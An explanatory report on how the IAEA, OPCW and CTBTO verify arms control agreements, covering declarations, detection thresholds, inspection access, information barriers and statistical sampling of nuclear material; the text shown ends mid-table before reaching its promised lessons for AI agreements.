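# How international agencies verify arms control agreements: inspection tools, budgets, outside experts, and lessons for AI agreements

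## What international inspection agencies do and what their findings mean

Arms control verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have handed much of this work to international agencies, whose inspectors visit sites, measure materials, read instruments and report to the member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, uses measures called safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, watches for nuclear explosions.

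The IAEA's founding Statute lists both spreading peaceful nuclear technology and applying safeguards among its functions. Most of its inspection work comes from a later treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, which obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Each such state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. Most also have an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them had Additional Protocols.

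Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention commits a state to accepting OPCW inspections. The CTBTO is in a weaker position because the 1996 test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. A preparatory commission runs the monitoring network in the meantime, but the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

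| Agency | What it checks | Members | Legal status | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material stays in peaceful use | About 180 member states; 191 states with safeguards agreements | Statute in force since 1957; inspection rights come from an agreement with each state | Nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 |
| OPCW | States destroy chemical weapons and make no new ones | 193 states | Convention in force since 1997 | Oversaw the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared agent, completed in 2023 |
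| CTBTO | No state conducts a nuclear explosion | 187 signatories | Treaty not in force; a preparatory commission operates the network | More than 300 of 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories |

The IAEA's figure for 2025 comes from a video the agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) also gives nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for the same year. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field at over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). These totals average about two verifications per location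 a year and a little under five inspector-days per verification, although effort is very uneven across sites.

### From declaration to political decision

Most verification follows a cycle. A state submits a declaration, which is a formal account of its relevant materials, sites and activities. Inspectors check the declaration, and analysts compare the results with other information. The agency then reaches a finding, and governments decide how to respond. An ordinary inspection of a power reactor illustrates these steps.

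A state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, first sends the IAEA the plant's design, including where the operator stores fuel and the routes the fuel can take. From then on, the state reports every shipment and receipt, and after each stocktaking it sends a list of the items on site. The list might show 193 fuel assemblies in the core, 64 fresh ones in storage and 820 spent ones in the cooling pool. Each assembly is a bundle of fuel rods about four metres long with a serial number. Single assemblies matter because a spent one holds roughly 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb.

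Inspectors prefer to visit during refuelling, when the reactor lid is off and they can see into the core. They compare the operator's records with the reports the state sent to the IAEA. They count the fuel assemblies, read serial numbers and hold a radiation detector to some of the fresh fuel. Spent fuel glows faintly in water, and inspectors look for this glow through a viewing device at the edge of the pool to check for dummy assemblies. They also check the agency's seals and collect the camera recordings made since their last visit.

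At headquarters, analysts compare the fresh fuel that the supplier country reported sending with the fuel that the reactor's country reported receiving, and they review the recordings for movements the operator did not report. If the inspectors counted 819 assemblies in the pool and the list has 820, the agency asks the operator about it. The explanation is usually mundane, such as a clerical error or an assembly that staff moved after drawing up the list. If the gap remains unexplained, staff refer it to more senior officials. The results also go to a group of IAEA staff who evaluate the state as a whole, using everything the agency knows about its nuclear programme.

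The timing of such work can be important because spent fuel assemblies are hard to recount once they are sealed in a heavy cask. The Bushehr power plant was the only Iranian site where inspectors were working in October 2026. Its operator planned to move spent fuel into dry storage early in 2027, and Grossi told the Council that the two sides were arranging for equipment to verify the fuel first.

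Each June the secretariat presents its findings for the previous year to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board, rather than the inspectors, decides whether the facts amount to a breach and whether to report a state to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 it reported Iran for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), by a vote of 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). Even a sound technical finding may not lead to common action. When the Council took the matter up in October, Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda.

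The other agencies divide the work differently. At the OPCW, an Executive Council of 41 states makes the political decisions. The CTBTO's data centre processes the signals and sends them to the member states, and each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

### Correct and complete

Counting the assemblies shows whether the state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed items exist in the stated places and amounts. It does not show whether the declaration is complete, because a state could account for every gram at its declared reactor and still enrich uranium in a building it never mentioned. Iraq did much the same before 1991, running a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared material, and the discovery of that programme led to the Additional Protocol.

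Correctness is easier to check than completeness because inspectors can work from the list. They know how many items there should be, so they can draw a random sample and calculate their chance of catching a discrepancy. Checking completeness means looking for items missing from the list, which could be anywhere in the state's territory. The IAEA looks for undeclared steps towards a weapon partly through visits under the Additional Protocol and partly through desk work at headquarters, where staff collect and check information from many sources and reassess what the state is technically able to build. These methods don't produce a detection probability as well founded as one calculated from a random sample.

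Chemical inspectors also face both questions, since a state may misreport a stockpile or leave part of it out. Verifying the test ban is almost entirely about completeness. A party's declaration amounts to a promise not to test, and the network monitors for any event that contradicts it.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Any inspection can miss a violation or raise an alarm about a state that has done nothing wrong. With a given set of instruments, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose a measurement of a plant's stock has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the agency raises an alarm whenever the shortfall exceeds 1.64 kg. If nothing is missing, there will still be an alarm 5 per cent of the time. If 2 kg has been stolen, there will be an alarm about 64 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.33 kg cuts false alarms to 1 per cent, but it also cuts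 the chance of detecting the theft to about 37 per cent. The agency can reduce both errors at once by spending more money on better instruments or more measurements.

Because violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate is a problem. Suppose two of 180 states are cheating, and an inspection system catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest states. On average, it will flag about nine honest states and just under two cheats, so most of the accusations would be false. This is why an agency responds to an anomaly with more questions and measurements before treating it as evidence of guilt. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first, requiring both to give an alarm would cut false alarms from about nine per round of inspection to fewer than one every two rounds, and would still catch 81 per cent of cheats. Real follow-up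 checks share some of their errors with the first, so the gain is smaller. They also take time, which a cheating state can use to its advantage.

The same arithmetic explains why "no indication of diversion" is weaker than proof of compliance. (Diversion means moving declared nuclear material out of peaceful use.) Let *p* be the probability of a violation before the inspection, *m* the chance that the inspection misses one, and *f* the false-alarm rate. After a clean result the probability is

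P(violation | clean result) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

How much a clean result lowers suspicion depends on how hard the inspectors looked and where. For example, a state may be thought 5 per cent likely to be cheating before an inspection that has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the inspection catches nine violations in ten, a clean result lowers that likelihood to about 0.6 per cent. If it catches half of them, the likelihood falls only to 2.7 per cent. If the violation would be in a place where inspectors never look, the chance of an alarm is 5 per cent whether or not the state is cheating, so a clean result leaves the likelihood at 5 per cent.

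The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a comprehensive evaluation of all relevant information as essential for establishing that there are "no indications of the diversion" of declared material. If the agency finds no such indications after enough work, it infers that the material remained in peaceful activities. It declines to draw that inference when it has not been able to do the work. In late 2026 it reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" in Iran, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency was neither accusing Iran of diverting material nor clearing it.

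### What the annual conclusions cover

The IAEA publishes its conclusions for all states together once a year. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175, but what it concluded differed greatly between states. The IAEA's summary of its Safeguards Statement for that year breaks the total down as follows.

| Group of states, 2024 | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
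| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation under way | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, with agreements on particular items | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| The five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
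| Outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |

Only the 75 states in the first row have what the agency calls the broader conclusion, which covers whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. For 92 others, the agency could vouch only for declared material. The 15 states without a conclusion all had small quantities protocols, which are meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. Iran had enrichment plants, so it must have been among the 92, in the group of 31, even though the agency's questions about its programme had by then been open for years.

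The protocols that blocked the other 15 are based on a standard text from 1974, which suspends both a state's duty to send an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify anything there. In 2005 the Board called this a weakness and approved a revised text, but each state has to agree to the change. The IAEA eventually stopped drawing conclusions for states that had not agreed. There is probably nothing to find in most of these countries, but the agency cannot confirm this.

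For 2025, the number of states with a conclusion rose to 179, according to the figure Grossi gave the Security Council. Compared with the 191 states in the symposium video, that leaves 12 without one, close to the 13 that still had the old protocol in mid-2025. The number of broader conclusions stayed at 75, with 63 evaluations under way, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The agency again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared, but it saw no sign of a proliferation problem there. It drew no conclusion for previously declared material at several Iranian facilities. Grossi's total does not show whether he counted Iran among the 179.

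### Inspection by the parties, and a treaty without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, instead inspected each other's missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched, and each posted a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the visiting team could pick one missile, count the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design, and compare the count with the number the hosts had just declared.

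In this arrangement, governments send their own inspectors, whom they trust, to see the evidence first-hand. An IAEA member, by contrast, mostly has to accept the agency's conclusion without seeing the underlying data, which the agency keeps confidential to protect the inspected state. Reciprocity also helps, because a side that blocks the other's inspectors can expect to lose its own access.

But there was nobody to settle disputes. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, Russia denied it, and the dispute continued until the United States withdrew in 2019. New START inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Mutual inspection is also hard to extend beyond a few rich states, because most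 governments have neither the specialists nor the satellites for it. If 190 countries each inspected all the others, there would be 35,910 separate inspection relationships, whereas one agency can inspect each state once on behalf of all.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate, only a small support office in Geneva and a yearly exchange of information that many parties skip. The Soviet Union joined and went on to build a very large secret weapons programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol with declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft. The United States argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons and a small seed stock is easy to hide. It also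 argued that inspections would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. Supporters accepted that the protocol could not prove compliance, but thought the risk of a visit would make cheating harder and more expensive.

Without inspectors, a party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022 over allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Its draft resolution for an investigation got two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions.

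## Setting what must be detected, how soon and with what access

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make one. That promise is too general to guide an inspector, who has to decide which items to count at a particular plant and how often to come back. The IAEA therefore had to decide how much missing nuclear material would matter and how quickly its inspectors should detect the loss. It also needed the right to enter the places where the evidence might be.

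The IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives the technical objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. It does not define "timely" or "significant".

The IAEA left the definitions to a standing group of technical advisers. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the group took several years and proposed figures in 1977. The agency accepted the figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, rather than as requirements. Nearly fifty years later, it still uses the same basic scheme.

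### Amounts and deadlines

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is larger than the amount in a finished weapon because it includes the material a state would lose in chemical processing and machining. The timeliness goal is the target time for inspectors to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. It depends mainly on what the IAEA calls the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

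| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

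Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and low enriched uranium is below 20 per cent. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and its significant quantity is 10 tonnes.

The conversion times assume that the state has already built every secret plant it needs, tested the process and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They leave out the time for transport and final assembly. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives the timeliness goals and allows longer ones in states for which the agency has drawn the broader conclusion. In those states, the agency has found no sign of secret plants where stolen material could go.

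If each spent fuel assembly at the reactor in the previous section holds 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, two of them hold 8 to 10 kg, which is at least one significant quantity (8 kg). Inspectors therefore need a plan that can reveal within three months the loss of two assemblies from the pool. The pool's 820 assemblies contain between 410 and about 510 significant quantities.

Fresh fuel is less urgent. An assembly might contain 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, or about 21 kg of uranium-235, so a state would have to take four assemblies to get a significant quantity and then enrich the uranium much further. One check a year meets the goal for fresh fuel, but the pool needs checks between refuellings, which can be 18 months apart. If the reactor used fresh fuel containing plutonium, the goal for that fuel would be one month.

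### Objections to the figures

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large. By the NRDC's estimates, a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. A state with little expertise would need 3 kg of plutonium for the same yield.

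The size of the discrepancy depends on the bomb's yield. The NRDC estimated that an inexperienced state would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton weapon, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Those figures are much closer to the IAEA's, especially after allowing for losses. But the IAEA's definition covers any nuclear explosive, and by the NRDC's estimates even an inexperienced state could make a small one with less than half the IAEA's amount of plutonium.

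The figure for low enriched uranium is also awkward, because it is the same for all uranium enriched below 20 per cent, and most of the enrichment work is already complete by the time uranium approaches that level. Cochran considered 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, which contains about 75 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one significant quantity. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities.

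Lower thresholds would be difficult to apply at plants that process plutonium in bulk. Cochran described a small reprocessing plant that chemically separates plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. That fuel contains about 800 kg of plutonium, and the plant's records and measurements typically differ by 0.5 to 1 per cent of that, or 4 to 8 kg. This difference is at most one significant quantity now, but it would be up to eight if the threshold were 1 kg, and the IAEA's measurements would not be accurate enough to meet its detection goal.

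The deadlines are open to criticism too. Cochran accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for shaping metal because Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. With a one-month goal, a state that took metal just after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Spent fuel may not take much longer if the state has prepared. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a simple reprocessing plant could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. Building the plant would take four to six months, but a state could do that before taking any fuel.

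Even an immediate alarm would leave governments little time. In 2026, at least three weeks passed between the Board's vote to report Iran and the Security Council's meeting. The timeliness goals therefore do more to deter a state, which cannot be sure of finishing before someone notices, than to guarantee that other governments could stop it. Cochran also noted that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied, because the agency lacked money and some member states resisted.

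### Plans for individual states

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up standard inspection rules, the Safeguards Criteria. The agency assumed that any country might have secret plants ready to process diverted material, though few do. The rules based the frequency and extent of checks on the type of facility and the material in it. A country with many reactors therefore took up a lot of inspection time even if there was little reason to suspect it.

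In the early 2000s the IAEA began writing a separate plan for each state. Agency staff list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. In one example from its 2022 glossary, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility and makes the plutonium into metal at a hidden location. Detecting any of these steps could expose the scheme, so staff set a target for each. A target might be a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. Staff then choose the visits and desk work needed to meet the targets.

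The plan takes account of the state's industry and technical skills, the quality of its nuclear accounting and its cooperation with inspectors. Staff do not try to judge whether the state intends to build a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the agency had plans for 130 states with comprehensive agreements by the end of 2018, and these states held 97 per cent of the nuclear material, measured in significant quantities.

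This flexibility has caused disputes. Russia complained that the IAEA was asking states to accept measures outside their agreements. In 2018 Russia proposed that the IAEA stop writing new plans unless the state concerned requested one, but the final resolution did not include this proposal. The IAEA says the plans create no new rights or obligations. It can choose how often to use each kind of access, but it can only use the kinds that the state's agreements allow.

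### What inspectors may enter

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, including any it has hidden, but inspectors' ordinary right of entry is much narrower. On a **routine inspection**, they may go only to the "strategic points" the agency and the state agreed for each facility, and may examine its accounting records. At a reactor, these points might include the fresh fuel store and the spent fuel pool. The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice for others. It may also carry out some routine inspections without warning.

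There are limits on how much routine inspection a state has to accept. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days a year. For a facility with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the maximum is

30 × √*L* person-days a year

or 450 if that is higher. For plutonium, *L* is the plant's stock or annual flow in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant separating 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could therefore receive about 2,680 person-days, enough for seven inspectors every day. Because of the square root, a plant with four times as much plutonium gets only twice as much inspection. An agreement with this formula accepts less scrutiny per kilogram at the largest plants.

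Routine inspections make up most of the agency's fieldwork, and it has found ways to make them less predictable. At some fuel factories, the operator sends each day's receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date and check the factory against those reports. They may also visit two facilities at once, in case the state is moving the same fuel between them to cover a shortage.

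**Design information verification** checks a nuclear facility's building and equipment. A state must provide preliminary plans as soon as it decides to build a facility. Inspectors later compare the finished plant with the plans and look for any unreported way to process or remove material, such as an extra pipe. The agency also uses the plans to choose where to take measurements and place cameras. It can repeat the comparison until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned, so it can find changes made long after the first inspection.

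To go further, the IAEA usually relies on the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997 after the discoveries in Iraq. A state with a protocol also has to declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its exports of specialised equipment. **Complementary access** lets inspectors visit such places on three grounds:

- At a nuclear site or a mine, they can make selective visits to check for undeclared nuclear material.
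- At other locations, they can go to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it.
- At a closed facility, they can confirm that the state has decommissioned it.

The agency gives 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. When inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases, which gives the operator little time to remove equipment. For example, they might ask to enter a workshop beside a reactor, take radiation readings and wipe surfaces to collect samples for later analysis.

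The Additional Protocol limits the IAEA's searches. The agency may not use complementary access "mechanistically or systematically" to check everything in a declaration, and a state that cannot provide access to certain places may offer an alternative, such as a neighbouring location. South Africa went further after dismantling its nuclear weapons, giving the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", which allowed inspectors to reconstruct the programme's history (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). This worked because the government wanted to show that it had nothing left to hide.

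A **special inspection** can go beyond the agreed strategic points, even in a state without an Additional Protocol. The IAEA may seek one if the state reports an unusual event, such as a loss of material. It may also seek one if it decides that the state's information, the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections are together not enough for it to do its job. The agency must consult the state and needs its agreement to enter the additional places. If the state refuses, the Board can declare that action is essential and urgent and call on the state to comply, but inspectors cannot force their way in.

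The agency has rarely used this power. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992 to clear up small-scale plutonium work under its former communist government. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council. Requesting a special inspection is now close to making a public accusation, so the agency has a strong incentive to try other means first.

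### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Inspectors might see companies' trade secrets or information that could help another country make nuclear weapons. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can therefore ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect such information. For example, the state might cover a machine or switch off a display. However, the limits must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. If a cover could be hiding something relevant, the state has to offer inspectors another way to check.

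Enrichment plants already had a similar arrangement. In the early 1980s, six countries worked out how to inspect plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. The design of these machines is valuable and useful for making weapons, so inspectors do much of their work outside the centrifuge hall. They can also enter the hall at short notice to look for changes in the pipework and take samples that might reveal higher enrichment than the operator declared. The number of visits depends on the plant's design. The arrangement gives the IAEA a chance to catch illicit enrichment without studying the centrifuges in detail.

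Even ordinary measurements of a nuclear warhead may be secret. Gamma rays from a plutonium part can reveal its composition, and neutrons can help determine its mass. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the IAEA verify material that the two countries no longer needed for weapons.

They developed a system with an information barrier. Instruments inside a shielded enclosure measure a closed container, and a computer checks the results against agreed attributes, for example that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapon-grade and that its mass exceeds a set minimum. The inspectors see only a pass or fail light, and the measurements stay inside the enclosure. If the minimum were 2 kg, a 4 kg warhead component and a 2.1 kg lump of the same metal would both pass. Inspectors would know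 that the container held at least 2 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, but not whether it had ever been in a warhead.

Prototypes showed that the idea could work. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated a related system to Russian specialists at Los Alamos, using a classified plutonium component. Russian scientists built another and demonstrated it in the closed city of Sarov in 2009. The Trilateral Initiative only had time to examine methods for plutonium, so it did not solve the problem for classified uranium components.

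Neither country ever put its weapons material under the system. Mayhew and colleagues blame a loss of political momentum and two unresolved questions. One was what would count as irreversible, since the agency needed to know that verified material could not return to weapons. The other was how to authenticate the equipment. Inspectors may worry that a device built by the host country contains a hidden switch for the green light, while the host may worry that a device built by the inspectors secretly records the measurements.

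One possible solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart. They can also test the device on unclassified objects with known properties. But the host will not want the inspectors to take away a device that has measured a warhead component, in case it still contains secret data. Britain and Norway worked on information barriers and managed access from 2007 to 2015, and larger groups of countries have continued the research. Their exercises have improved the methods but have not led to an agreement to inspect real warheads being dismantled.

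### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger verification?

It might seem natural to demand the most intrusive inspections for the most dangerous weapons. To see whether governments do this, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, compared 31 agreements from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

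| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of verification mechanisms | 2.0 |
| Depth of access | 2.0 |
| Whether inspections are automatic or a party can delay or reject them | 1.5 |
| How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Whether inspectors are independent of the parties | Lower |
| Provisions for national monitoring, such as satellites | Lower |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were many exceptions. The American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on nuclear missiles scored highest: 58.69 for START I, 56.84 for New START and 53.74 for the INF Treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, although it covers weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights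 over other members' territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons.

Miars and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand strict inspections and similar abilities to carry them out, whereas agreements among many countries tend to be weaker. The Iran deal doesn't fit this explanation well, because several powers negotiated it and only Iran had to accept the inspections. The technology probably matters too, since missiles are large, easy to count and have no civilian counterpart, unlike the equipment for making biological weapons.

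The scoring system also affects the result. The Antarctic Treaty gives observers complete freedom to enter any station at any time, but it scored only 17.35. The system rewards the number of mechanisms and the stages of a weapon's life covered, so it favours long, detailed treaties over a short one with a very broad right of access. It also gives little credit for independent inspectors, the main advantage of an international agency. Users can change the weights in the online version, which changes the rankings.

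Miars and colleagues produced the comparison at a two-day research event in April 2026 and give no margin of error for the 14-point gap. They scored what the agreements provide for, so New START came second even though its inspections stopped in 2020. The 31 agreements are only about a quarter of the 128 in the database. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reported, from a separate analysis of all 128 covering 1817 to 2021, that 40 per cent of the regulated weapons had no oversight at all.

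## Checking declared nuclear material by accounts, measurement and sampling

Inspectors check a plant's nuclear material much as auditors check a company's stock. They go through the records, count the items, measure some of them and calculate whether anything is missing. This works best when the material comes in separate, sealed pieces, such as the fuel assemblies at a reactor.

Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it handle gases, powders and liquids, so their staff have to weigh or sample the material. Every measurement has some error, and a little material sticks to the equipment or goes out with the waste, so the records and the measurements almost never agree exactly, even if nobody has taken anything.

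An imaginary factory makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Once a year its staff stop production, clean out the equipment and put all the powder into 200 sealed cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. The store then holds 400 kg, or 50 significant quantities. The inspectors want to know whether as little as 8 kg is missing.

### Records and counting

The IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Smaller zones make it easier to locate a loss but require more measurements at the boundaries.

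For each zone, inspectors start with the amount recorded at the last stocktaking, add what came in and subtract what went out. The result is the book inventory, the amount that should now be there. They check the entries against weighing records, laboratory results and delivery notes. They may also test the operator's scales and laboratory with standards whose values they know.

Two plants sometimes record different amounts for the same delivery. If the supplier recorded 100 kg and the factory measured 95 kg, the shipper-receiver difference is 5 kg. Either plant may have measured inaccurately, or material may have gone missing on the way. Analysts keep a running total of these differences because small errors in the same direction add up.

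Inspectors have to be especially careful with entries for waste and accidental losses. An operator who had removed 8 kg of plutonium could record it as waste, and the accounts would still balance. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists unverified entries of this kind among the ways to conceal a diversion.

The inspectors then count the cans and compare the labels with the operator's list. This would reveal a missing can, but not one that someone had emptied and filled with sand.

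### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between an item's declared and measured contents. It distinguishes three sizes of defect, which require different methods.

| Defect | What is missing from the item | Suitable method for a can of plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | All or most of the declared material | Handheld gamma-ray detector |
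| Partial | Part of the material, with a fraction still there | Neutron coincidence counter |
| Bias | Only a small fraction | Weighing and laboratory analysis |

The gamma-ray detector and the neutron counter are non-destructive, so the powder can stay in the can. These measurements generally compare the radiation from an item with a calibration based on similar items whose contents a laboratory has already analysed (Stern and Pepper, 2013).

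Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a handheld detector can quickly distinguish it from sand or lead. But plutonium powder absorbs much of its own radiation, so most of the gamma rays that escape come from the outer layer. A can with a thin layer of plutonium around a dummy core could therefore look full of plutonium.

Neutrons escape from the middle of the can much more easily. Some plutonium isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release two or three neutrons at almost the same moment. A neutron coincidence counter surrounds the can with detectors and registers neutrons that arrive close together. After subtracting the chance coincidences, inspectors can work out how much of these isotopes the can contains. They use the gamma-ray spectrum to find the proportions of the isotopes and then calculate the total plutonium. Moisture in the powder can distort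 the result because hydrogen slows neutrons. Uranium emits far fewer neutrons, so a counter for uranium has a small neutron source that makes some uranium atoms split.

Inspectors often cannot confirm a shortfall of 2 or 3 per cent with these instruments, so they weigh a few cans, take a small representative sample from each and send the samples to a laboratory. Chemists there dissolve the powder in acid and measure how much plutonium it contains.

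In one laboratory method, chemists add a known amount of an isotope that the sample barely contains, such as plutonium-244. If they add 1 mg and then find four atoms of the original plutonium for every atom they added, the sample contained about 4 mg. This method can be accurate to a few tenths of a per cent or better, but it uses up the sample, and shipping plutonium takes time. At uranium plants, inspectors can analyse samples on site with COMPUCEA, a portable system that uses X-rays and gamma rays to measure concentration and enrichment.

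Inspectors can't take samples from a spent fuel assembly in the same way. The viewing device at the edge of the pool can reveal gross defects, such as a dummy assembly. To look for missing rods, inspectors can place the assembly inside a ring of gamma-ray detectors called the Passive Gamma Emission Tomographic system. A computer uses the readings to build a cross-sectional image, much like a medical scan, that can reveal a single missing rod.

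### How many items to measure

Measuring all 200 cans would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. The operator must not know in advance which ones they will choose.

To get 8 kg, a state would have to empty at least four cans. In general, the smallest number of items it must falsify is

*D* = *M* / *x*, rounded up

where *M* is the amount the inspectors want to be able to detect and *x* is the amount in each item.

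If inspectors check *n* of the *N* cans, any particular can has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the check. If the chances for different cans were independent, the probability that all *D* falsified cans escape would be (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *D* times. The inspectors decide what probability of missing them all they will accept, which they call β, and set the two equal:

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D* = β

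Taking the *D*th root of both sides and rearranging gives the IAEA's sampling rule:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up

For the 200 cans, the IAEA's three common levels of verification give these sample sizes:

| Level | Chance of picking a falsified can | β | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.1 | 88 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | 32 |
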